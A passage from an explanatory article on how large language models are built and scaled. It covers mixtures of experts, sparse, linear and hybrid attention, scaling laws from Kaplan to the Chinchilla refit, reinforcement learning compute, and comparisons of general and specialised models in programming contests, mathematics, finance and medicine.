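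The savings can be large. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an earlier open model called Mixtral used 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token and matched Meta's Llama 2, which used all 70 billion. Gundlach and colleagues more cautiously assumed that mixtures of experts roughly double training efficiency. Mixtures save no memory, though, because the chips must hold every expert in case the router picks it.

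Training also has to spread tokens evenly across the experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore adds a small penalty to the loss when the tokens in a text are split very unevenly among the experts, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

Developers do not normally assign subjects to the experts, but some division by subject emerges in training, though it is partial and varies between models. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts five models used for questions on medicine, law, programming and other subjects. They scored each subject from 0 (it used the experts in the same proportions as every other subject) to 1 (it shared no experts with them). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 0.58 for medicine and 0.56 for law, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31 and 0.39. In the first few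 layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed rule chooses the experts from the token alone, whatever the text is about.

### The price of long inputs

Mixtures of experts don't reduce the work that attention requires. Attention compares each position with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. In 2017 attention still compared well with recurrent networks. The work in each layer grows roughly as *n*² × *d* for attention and *n* × *d*² for a recurrent network, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is now the length of each token's vector. With *d* = 512, attention needs about a tenth as much work as a recurrent network for a sentence of 50 tokens, but about 2,000 times as much for a text of a million tokens.

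Some models now accept a million tokens, which helps an agent that has to keep track of a large program and its own earlier steps. While writing, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with every token.

Developers can reduce both compute and cache size by letting each position use fewer of the earlier tokens, a method called **sparse attention**. DeepSeek-V4 merges groups of cache entries, and some of its layers then use only the most relevant merged entries. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, even though it uses more parameters per token. Other models limit most of their layers to a sliding window of recent tokens.

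Another solution brings back recurrence. **Linear attention** and **state-space** layers keep a fixed-size summary, however long the text gets. Kimi K3 uses a form of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention, which *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains. For each new token, the layer looks up what the summary holds under that token's key, compares this with the token's value and adds the difference to the summary. Older information fades at different rates in different parts of the summary.

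These layers avoid the old bottleneck because their updates are simple enough to rearrange. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the basic state-space update as *h*ₜ = *Ah*ₜ₋₁ + *Bx*ₜ, where *x*ₜ is the new input, *h*ₜ is the summary, and *A* and *B* are learned matrices. Substituting each step into the next gives

*h*ₜ = *Bx*ₜ + *ABx*ₜ₋₁ + *A*²*Bx*ₜ₋₂ + …

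The software can therefore compute every summary directly from the inputs, without waiting for the previous one. An LSTM can't do this because it applies a nonlinear function at each step. Mamba, a state-space design, varies the update with the input, so the simple sum no longer works. Software can still combine neighbouring steps in parallel, though, and Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, turns more of the work into matrix multiplication. Recurrence has returned in a form that suits GPUs, much as we would expect from Hooker's argument.

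But a summary of fixed size cannot hold everything. A model that relies only on such a summary may lose a phone number from 300 pages earlier, whereas full attention can still retrieve it. Many developers therefore build **hybrids**, which combine different kinds of layer. Kimi K3 has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports Moonshot's claim that linear attention, sparser experts and other changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. Developers have chosen layers mainly to save compute and memory, but the choice also affects how much of a model's reasoning people can read.

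### Designs in use in 2026

Hybrids are now common. Tan and colleagues classified 58 publicly documented designs, counting those that mix full attention with sliding windows as hybrids. They found no hybrids among the six designs from 2022 and 2023, nine among the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among the 27 from the first nine months of 2026. They also listed the attention designs of 11 leading open-weight models, six of which appear here.

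| Model | Parameters | Used per token | How layers use earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Compressed cache, with sparse attention in some layers |
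| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 60 sliding-window layers and 10 full-attention layers |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 57 sparse-attention layers and 3 full-attention layers |
| K2-Horizon-375B-A23B | 375 billion | 23 billion | Full attention in every layer |

Ten of the 11 use only some of their parameters for each token. All 11 have some way to retrieve individual earlier tokens. Purely recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV have stayed under 15 billion parameters, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

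A model can be strong without being a hybrid. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that, at its release, K2-Horizon was first or second among open-weight models on most coding and agent tests, though it was weaker in advanced science. MiniMax went from a hybrid to full attention and then to mostly sparse attention. Tan and colleagues warn against using their list to rank the designs, because the models also differ in size and training.

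Much of the variety comes from efforts to reduce the computing resources needed to run a model. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes how Alibaba's engineers worked out the resources needed for each phase of running a model, then used the results to decide which part of its sparse attention to make more efficient. DeepSeek made a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their leading models, but the open models from OpenAI and Google, gpt-oss and Gemma 4, mix full attention with sliding windows.

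### No part of the design is specific to a task

None of these architectures has a component for translation, programming or medicine. The attention formula is the same whether the tokens stand for French words or button presses. To test whether the transformer could handle a task other than translation, Vaswani and colleagues trained one in 2017 to mark the grammatical structure of English sentences, keeping most of the settings they had used for translation. Trained on only 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3 out of 100, and with millions more it reached 92.7. The best system of the time, which was built around grammar, scored 93.3.

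A developer who wants a narrow transformer therefore has to restrict something other than the architecture, such as the data. A model whose vocabulary consists only of chess moves can produce nothing else, but the same layers could have learned from text. Adapting a model to new data may also require very little change to the design. The 32,000 tokens added to the vocabulary of the model for Indian languages account for only about 0.5% of its parameters.

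Training can also narrow a model. After pretraining DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, all from the same kind of pretrained network. It then chose to merge them by training a single model to match their predictions, and released that model.

A company can also restrict how a model is used, for example by offering it only on a tax-advice page and blocking other questions. The model can still write code, and will do so for anyone who bypasses the restriction.

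## How scaling laws made size a plan

Developers can enlarge a transformer without redesigning it for any task. But a larger model costs more to train, and a company has to commit the money before it knows how good the model will be. A **scaling law**, a formula fitted to small training runs, makes that decision easier by predicting a larger model's loss from its size and the amount of text and compute used to train it.

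### Fitting a curve to small models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. (They left out parameters that only encode the vocabulary and positions, because the trend was cleaner without them.) Then they measured each model's loss on text kept out of training. On a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by ten, the results lay close to a straight line. This means the loss follows a power law. With plenty of text, the law for a model with *N* parameters was

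*L* = (*N*₀/*N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

where *N*₀ is a constant. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶ ≈ 0.95, a cut of 5%, whatever size the model was before. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% if the developer divides it well between parameters and text. To forecast a larger model, a researcher extends the line.

The shape of the network hardly affected its performance. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so developers could treat size as a single number. As models trained only on web pages grew, they also got better at predicting text from books and Wikipedia, at nearly the same rate as on web pages.

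The same work gave a simple rule for the cost of training. Passing one token through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

For a mixture of experts, *N* includes only the parameters that each token uses. The rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens in attention, which is small for short texts.

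A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Several laboratories did much the same, training GPT-3 and most of the larger models that followed it on around 300 billion tokens.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

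That advice turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained models of several sizes on each of nine fixed compute budgets. The smallest models had too few parameters to make good use of the text, the largest were trained on too little text, and models in between had the lowest loss. With ten times the compute, the best choice was to increase both model size and the amount of text about 3.2 times.

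Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured some losses partway through, when the rate was still high. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss. Most of their models were also very small.

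Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to all their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

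DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The new results implied that a model about a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would perform better for the same compute. DeepMind built one and named it Chinchilla. The table applies the formula to both models, using less heavily rounded constants from the source files of the 2022 paper (*E* = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849).

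| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by the 6*ND* rule | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Penalty for size (*A*/*N*ᵅ) | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Penalty for text (*B*/*D*ᵝ) | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.921 |

Limited training text added four times as much to Gopher's predicted loss as limited size did, so using fewer parameters to free up compute for more text was a good trade. The predicted gain looks tiny: the geometric average probability of the correct token rises from 14.0% to 14.6%.

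Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on actual tasks. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On 62 tasks from BIG-Bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to tests of text prediction, because Chinchilla's larger training set might have included more of the test passages.

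The constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. They refitted the same formula and got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. One of the lead researchers on the 2022 paper confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β to 0.28 had made the fit even worse.

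The refitted constants imply that Chinchilla, with 20 tokens per parameter, was close to the best split between size and text. For a fixed amount of computing, 1% more parameters means about 1% less text, which lowers the size penalty by about α% and raises the text penalty by about β%. The best split is therefore where α times the size penalty equals β times the text penalty, and with the new constants both products are about 0.028 for Chinchilla. The old constants implied a best split of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods had given roughly 20. The refit still predicts that Chinchilla should beat Gopher, with a loss of 1.974 against 2.000.

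Twenty tokens per parameter is only a guide, though. The best ratio varies with the quality of the text, and the guide ignores the cost of running the model after training. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer. By the 6*ND* rule, Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on nearly 40 tokens per parameter.

### Planning a large run

The largest of the nine compute budgets in DeepMind's experiment was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/190 of the compute used to train Gopher. From runs of that size, DeepMind could work out that its next large model should be much smaller than Gopher. Few laboratories can afford to train a frontier model several times to find the best design, so they have good reason to test designs on small models first. The curves also show when a design that does well at small scale will fall behind. For example, the transformer's advantage over older recurrent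 networks grew with compute.

The forecasts have since improved somewhat. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the two earlier ones. In one test, its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth as large as that of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but in another the two were nearly equally accurate.

Scaling laws also gave laboratories a reason to train on many subjects at once. Suppose a company has only 1.4 trillion tokens of suitable text. With the refitted constants, even an infinitely large model would lower the loss only from Chinchilla's 1.97 to 1.89, because the penalty for limited text would stay the same. A company that used only medical text would probably reach such a limit early. The constants would differ for medical text, but any fixed supply would eventually limit the model. With a broad mixture, the company can keep adding both parameters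 and text, and a single run improves the model at medicine, programming and French. DeepMind's one change of plan raised scores in 51 exam subjects without a separate project for any of them.

But the formula predicts average loss, while customers pay for what a model can do. DeepMind could not have used it to predict that Chinchilla would score 67.6% on MMLU, or that it would get worse at formal logic. Competitive forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to be 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that more than a year earlier. As the dispute over emergent abilities showed, a laboratory may know quite precisely what loss a given budget will achieve and still be surprised by what the model can do.

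### "The Bitter Lesson"

The argument for relying on computation is older than these formulas. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew it from 70 years of AI research. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then stalls, and a general method that can use more computation overtakes their approach. Sutton attributed this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Researchers design for the computers they have, and a few years later they have far more powerful ones.

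Many researchers had tried to capture how strong chess players think, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in the 1970s, and neural networks later replaced those methods. In computer vision, networks that learned from images replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

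The examples in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" support general *methods*, though readers sometimes take them as support for a single general model. Deep Blue and AlphaGo each played only one game. A company could accept the whole essay and still train one large network for translation and another for programming. To justify one model for everything, it would also need a reason to share training across tasks, such as the wide range of skills a model can learn from text.

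Sutton also chose prominent successes. Two of them are board games, in which a computer can play against itself as often as needed and the winner is always clear, and medicine has no equivalent. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the pattern has kept recurring but asks what range of problems it holds for. The winning systems also still relied on human design. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks had convolution built in, a structure that applies the same detector to every part of an image. And Chinchilla beat Gopher with no more compute because people had thought harder about how to use it.

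### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

For several years, "scaling" mostly meant pretraining. Pretraining took 90–99% of all training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. Since then, developers have greatly expanded the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model.

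Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). In most of them, a model with 8 billion parameters practised maths problems with checkable answers, and the researchers measured how often it solved 1,000 other problems. The share it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

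*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*₁ − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*½/*C*)ˢ)

Here *R*₀ is the starting score, *R*₁ is the ceiling, *C*½ is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. If *s* is 1, using *C*½ gives half the gain, twice that gives two thirds, and four times that gives four fifths.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last step raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led early had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that compared them only on short runs would have picked the wrong one.

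These forecasts don't reach nearly as far as those for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues predicted a run twice as long as the part they had fitted, whereas DeepMind planned Chinchilla partly from nine budgets that were all at least 190 times smaller than Gopher's. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found forecasts reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so for coding and planning. It also found that most runs end long before the curve flattens, so a simpler formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount, fits about as well.

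The size of a pretrained model still matters when it is trained further with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with the work of Khatri and colleagues, reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched an 8-billion-parameter model after a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes in the later stages of training, so those stages go faster.

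Developers can also use more compute when running the model, by letting it write a longer chain of thought. Each token takes about 2*N* FLOP to produce. Khatri and colleagues usually allowed 12,288 tokens for thinking and 2,048 for the solution, so a model that used its full allowance needed about seven times as much compute as it would have needed to write the solution alone.

Another way to use the compute is to make several attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 44 attempts have a 99% chance, so the last 34 add about half as much as the first ten. This calculation overstates the benefit, because a model that misreads a problem once is likely to misread it again, and a person or program still has to pick out the correct answer.

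A company pays to train a model once but pays for its reasoning on every question. Training can still be a good investment because a better model gets more from each reasoning token. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* found that companies gave similar amounts of compute to training and running models, and expected the two to grow together.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. That run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 900 times as much as Gopher's. Some 2026 models may well have taken more, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the figures.

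Data centres have grown to match. In December 2025, Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or about one the size of Grok 4's.

However, training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, each will need a larger share of the world's chips or much more time on them.

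### Whether the returns are fading

The scaling laws themselves predict diminishing returns. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, halving the loss takes about a million times (2²⁰) as much compute, and they noted that the curve "must flatten out eventually". The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a lower figure because it separates out the part of the loss that no model can remove. Halving the rest takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the text, or 49 times the compute. Companies have kept progress going by increasing compute exponentially. People disagree about whether smaller and smaller reductions in loss still produce skills worth paying for.

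Developers may run out of text to train on. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best pretraining run for Grok 4's budget would use about 41 trillion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. Andrew Ng has said that developers have already used nearly all the public web text. They now rely heavily on text that models generate, and on reinforcement learning, which needs problems more than documents. Khatri and colleagues' models went through the same set of about 53,000 maths problems several times, writing new attempts each time. But reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so a shortage of text may slow progress more in history or law than in mathematics. That would make general models more uneven but would not stop their progress.

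The objection that loss does not measure usefulness has better evidence. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that many people found disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Pretraining had evidently become only part of what made a model useful. Lower loss does not make a model better behaved, either. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher but produced toxic text about as often.

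The gap between test scores and useful work persisted into late 2026. Epoch AI gave tasks from its staff's work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, argues that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like the trend in chip performance known as Moore's law, and that they have begun to fade. He is right about the first point, since a fitted curve may not hold beyond its data, and the formulas of 2020 and 2022 disagreed badly about how to divide computing power between model size and training data. According to *Čaká ju koniec?*, a news report from the Slovak site interez.sk, Marcus said in 2025 that he heard few companies describe that year's models as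 much more useful than the previous year's, despite their higher test scores.

That second claim has not held up well. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians may have become more willing to admit using AI, but that is unlikely to explain all of a sixfold increase in four months. Other fields may not follow as quickly, because reinforcement learning works best in mathematics, where answers can be checked.

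In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus cites Meta and xAI as failed experiments. Meta spent heavily on a model that was good but not outstanding, and Musk admitted that xAI had not been "built right first time around". These cases show that money and chips are not enough. xAI carried out the largest training run on public record, yet OpenAI and Anthropic held the top three places on Epoch AI's index in September 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic also train very large models, so their success counts against the idea that scaling has stopped working.

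Other sceptics accept that scaling works but doubt that it will be enough. Before leaving Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun said that enlarging language models would not produce human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling". He expects the next advances to come from new research on big computers. But the article found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon.

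By November 2026, Marcus was putting more weight on money. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) argues that models may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions going into them, and cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. He could be right even if every scaling law holds, because the laws predict how a larger training run will change the loss but not what anyone will pay for the resulting model.

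## Whether general models beat specialised ones

A scaling law predicts how much a larger model will improve on average, but a hospital or a bank wants to know whether a general model will do a particular job better than a system built for that job.

Arguments about whether general models beat specialised ones often mix up three claims. The first is that broad pretraining makes a model better in each separate field. The second is that more training in one field, or software built around the model for that field, improves it further. The third and strongest is that a model trained on one field alone beats a general model, with or without those additions. Most systems that people call specialised are general models with extra training, so their successes support the first two claims and have little bearing on the third.

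### OpenAI's entries for the informatics olympiad

The best-documented comparison comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Contestants get ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks that earn partial credit, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI built a special entry, o1-ioi, for the 2024 contest. OpenAI gave its general reasoning model, o1, more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, and engineers designed a procedure for choosing submissions. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, along with random test inputs. Software ran the programs on those inputs and grouped the ones whose outputs matched. It then ranked the groups, using a learned estimate of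 quality and penalties for failed tests, and submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the middle of the human field. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored about 156. OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, the general model that followed o1. This time the model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. o3 scored 395.64, well above the roughly 360 points needed for a gold medal.

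During training, o3 learned a version of what the engineers had designed by hand. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two programs' outputs.

o3's win over o1-ioi doesn't show that specialising was useless, because o3 also had much more reinforcement learning, and the version that took the olympiad test had learned from newer data. OpenAI's results on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, make it easier to see what each change contributed.

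| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| The same, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version), without the procedure | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising added 541 points to o1's rating, and more than half of that came from discarding programs that failed the public tests. o3's rating was 1,051 points higher than o1's. Nobody published a rating for o3 with the full selection procedure, so specialising might have helped it too.

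o3's improvement also reached work for which the olympiad procedure was not designed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o3 solved 22.8 percentage points more than o1 did.

OpenAI entered a group of general reasoning models in the next olympiad rather than building a special model for it. The group finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder (2025). A few weeks later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said the company had not trained any model specifically for that contest (quoted in Willison, 2025).

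At the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest series, OpenAI's system beat all 12 human finalists in the algorithm division and solved two problems that none of them could (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). The models behind it were general in the sense that OpenAI did not tune them for one event, though they had presumably still been trained on a great deal of programming.

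### NVIDIA's specialist in 2026

The first AI system to outscore every human contestant on a set of olympiad problems was a specialised one. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA ran it during the 2026 informatics olympiad, before the problems became public. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human. It kept to the contestants' time and submission limits and had no internet access, but it used up to 760 GPUs at once and was not an official entrant.

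NVIDIA further trained its general model Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, on solutions that another general model, GLM-5.2, had written for programming problems. During the contest, the model wrote 200 programs for a problem, and software submitted the ten that differed most from one another. The next prompt included their scores and some of the best programs so far. Five such rounds used up the 50 submissions, and in the last round the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200.

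NVIDIA had tried its training methods on the 2025 problems first. The table gives the average score from a single attempt at each problem, before any selection or correction.

| Model | Extra contest training | Score on the 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion parameters) | None | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then reinforcement learning | 48.5% |
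| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters) | None | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Solutions from GLM-5.2 | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | None by NVIDIA | 66.0% |

Contest training clearly helped both NVIDIA models, and the small one did better after it than the large one did before it. But the best specialist still did worse than GLM-5.2, the general model it had learned from. Part of the gain from specialising came from a weaker model catching up with a stronger general one.

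The rounds of correction raised the score far more than the extra training did. The version of Ultra trained on DeepSeek's solutions averaged 304 points from single attempts and 502 after five rounds, whereas the training had added only about 31. The changes NVIDIA made for the live contest may have added very little. Without them, five later runs on the 2026 problems averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live score was within the normal variation.

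Software of this kind can also raise the score of a model with no contest training. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI, write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem scored 300.10. Grouping the programs by their outputs and having the model compare the groups in a tournament scored 446.75, just above the gold threshold of 438.3.

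By the end of October 2026, general models no longer needed the help. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra got full marks on all the olympiad problems of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each model worked inside an ordinary coding agent and submitted one final program per problem without seeing any scores beforehand. Vals AI ran the test after the 2026 contest and with newer models, so the comparison with NVIDIA's system is not on equal terms. Still, the result fits the pattern of o1-ioi and o3, in which a specialised model outperformed the model it came from and a later general model then overtook it.

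### From AlphaProof to general models in mathematics

The same happened in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof combined a language model with the trial-and-error learning that DeepMind had used for Go. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. There were too few problems in Lean for AlphaProof to practise on, so DeepMind trained another network to translate a million problems into Lean from ordinary language.

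AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, according to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems*. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in under 20 seconds. AlphaProof spent up to three days on its problems, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

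A year later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points within the students' time limits, writing its proofs in ordinary language and using no tools. The Decoder reported that OpenAI described it as a general reasoning model with no training aimed at the olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that a version of Google's general model had also reached the gold-medal standard. That version was less purely general, because its training had included a collection of solutions to maths problems and some hints on approaching olympiad questions, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*.

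In 2026 the contest was no longer hard enough to show whether general models were better than specialised ones. The investor Deedy Das gave that year's problems to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and to a system from Axiom Math, a mathematics start-up. All four got full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants did, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

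General models have done very well on research problems, which are a harder test. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's Claude model. The proof came with 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). DeepMind had built a system around Lean in 2024, and two years later a general model could use Lean as a tool.

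### Finance, medicine and science

BloombergGPT, an early example from business, is a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained largely on its own archive of news, company filings and prices. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) recount in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that it beat GPT-3 on financial tasks, such as judging the mood of news about a share, but did less well outside finance. GPT-4 then outperformed it on specialised financial tasks too. GPT-4 had more training compute and more varied data, so this comparison can't separate the effect of breadth from that of size.

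Several medical studies avoid that problem by comparing a general model with a medical version of the same model. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at UltraMedical, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and extra medical training. On two tests of medical jargon, it did worse than the general version and was more overconfident. The extra training had given too much influence to the parts of the network that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising the model's knowledge.

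*MedMeta* (2026) compared how well Google's medical model, MedGemma, and the general Gemma wrote the conclusions of meta-analyses, articles that combine the results of many medical studies. MedGemma's conclusions were significantly better when both models had to rely on memory. When the models could read the relevant material, neither human experts nor AI judges found a significant difference. The medical training seems mainly to have helped MedGemma recall facts, so a hospital might gain more from a good search system than from a medical model.

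The benefit also depends on model size. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) tested general models that were pretrained further on medical text and then merged with versions that could follow instructions. Models with 7 billion parameters improved consistently, but a model with 24 billion got worse, perhaps partly because of the merging method. With or without the medical text, the larger model easily beat all the smaller ones.

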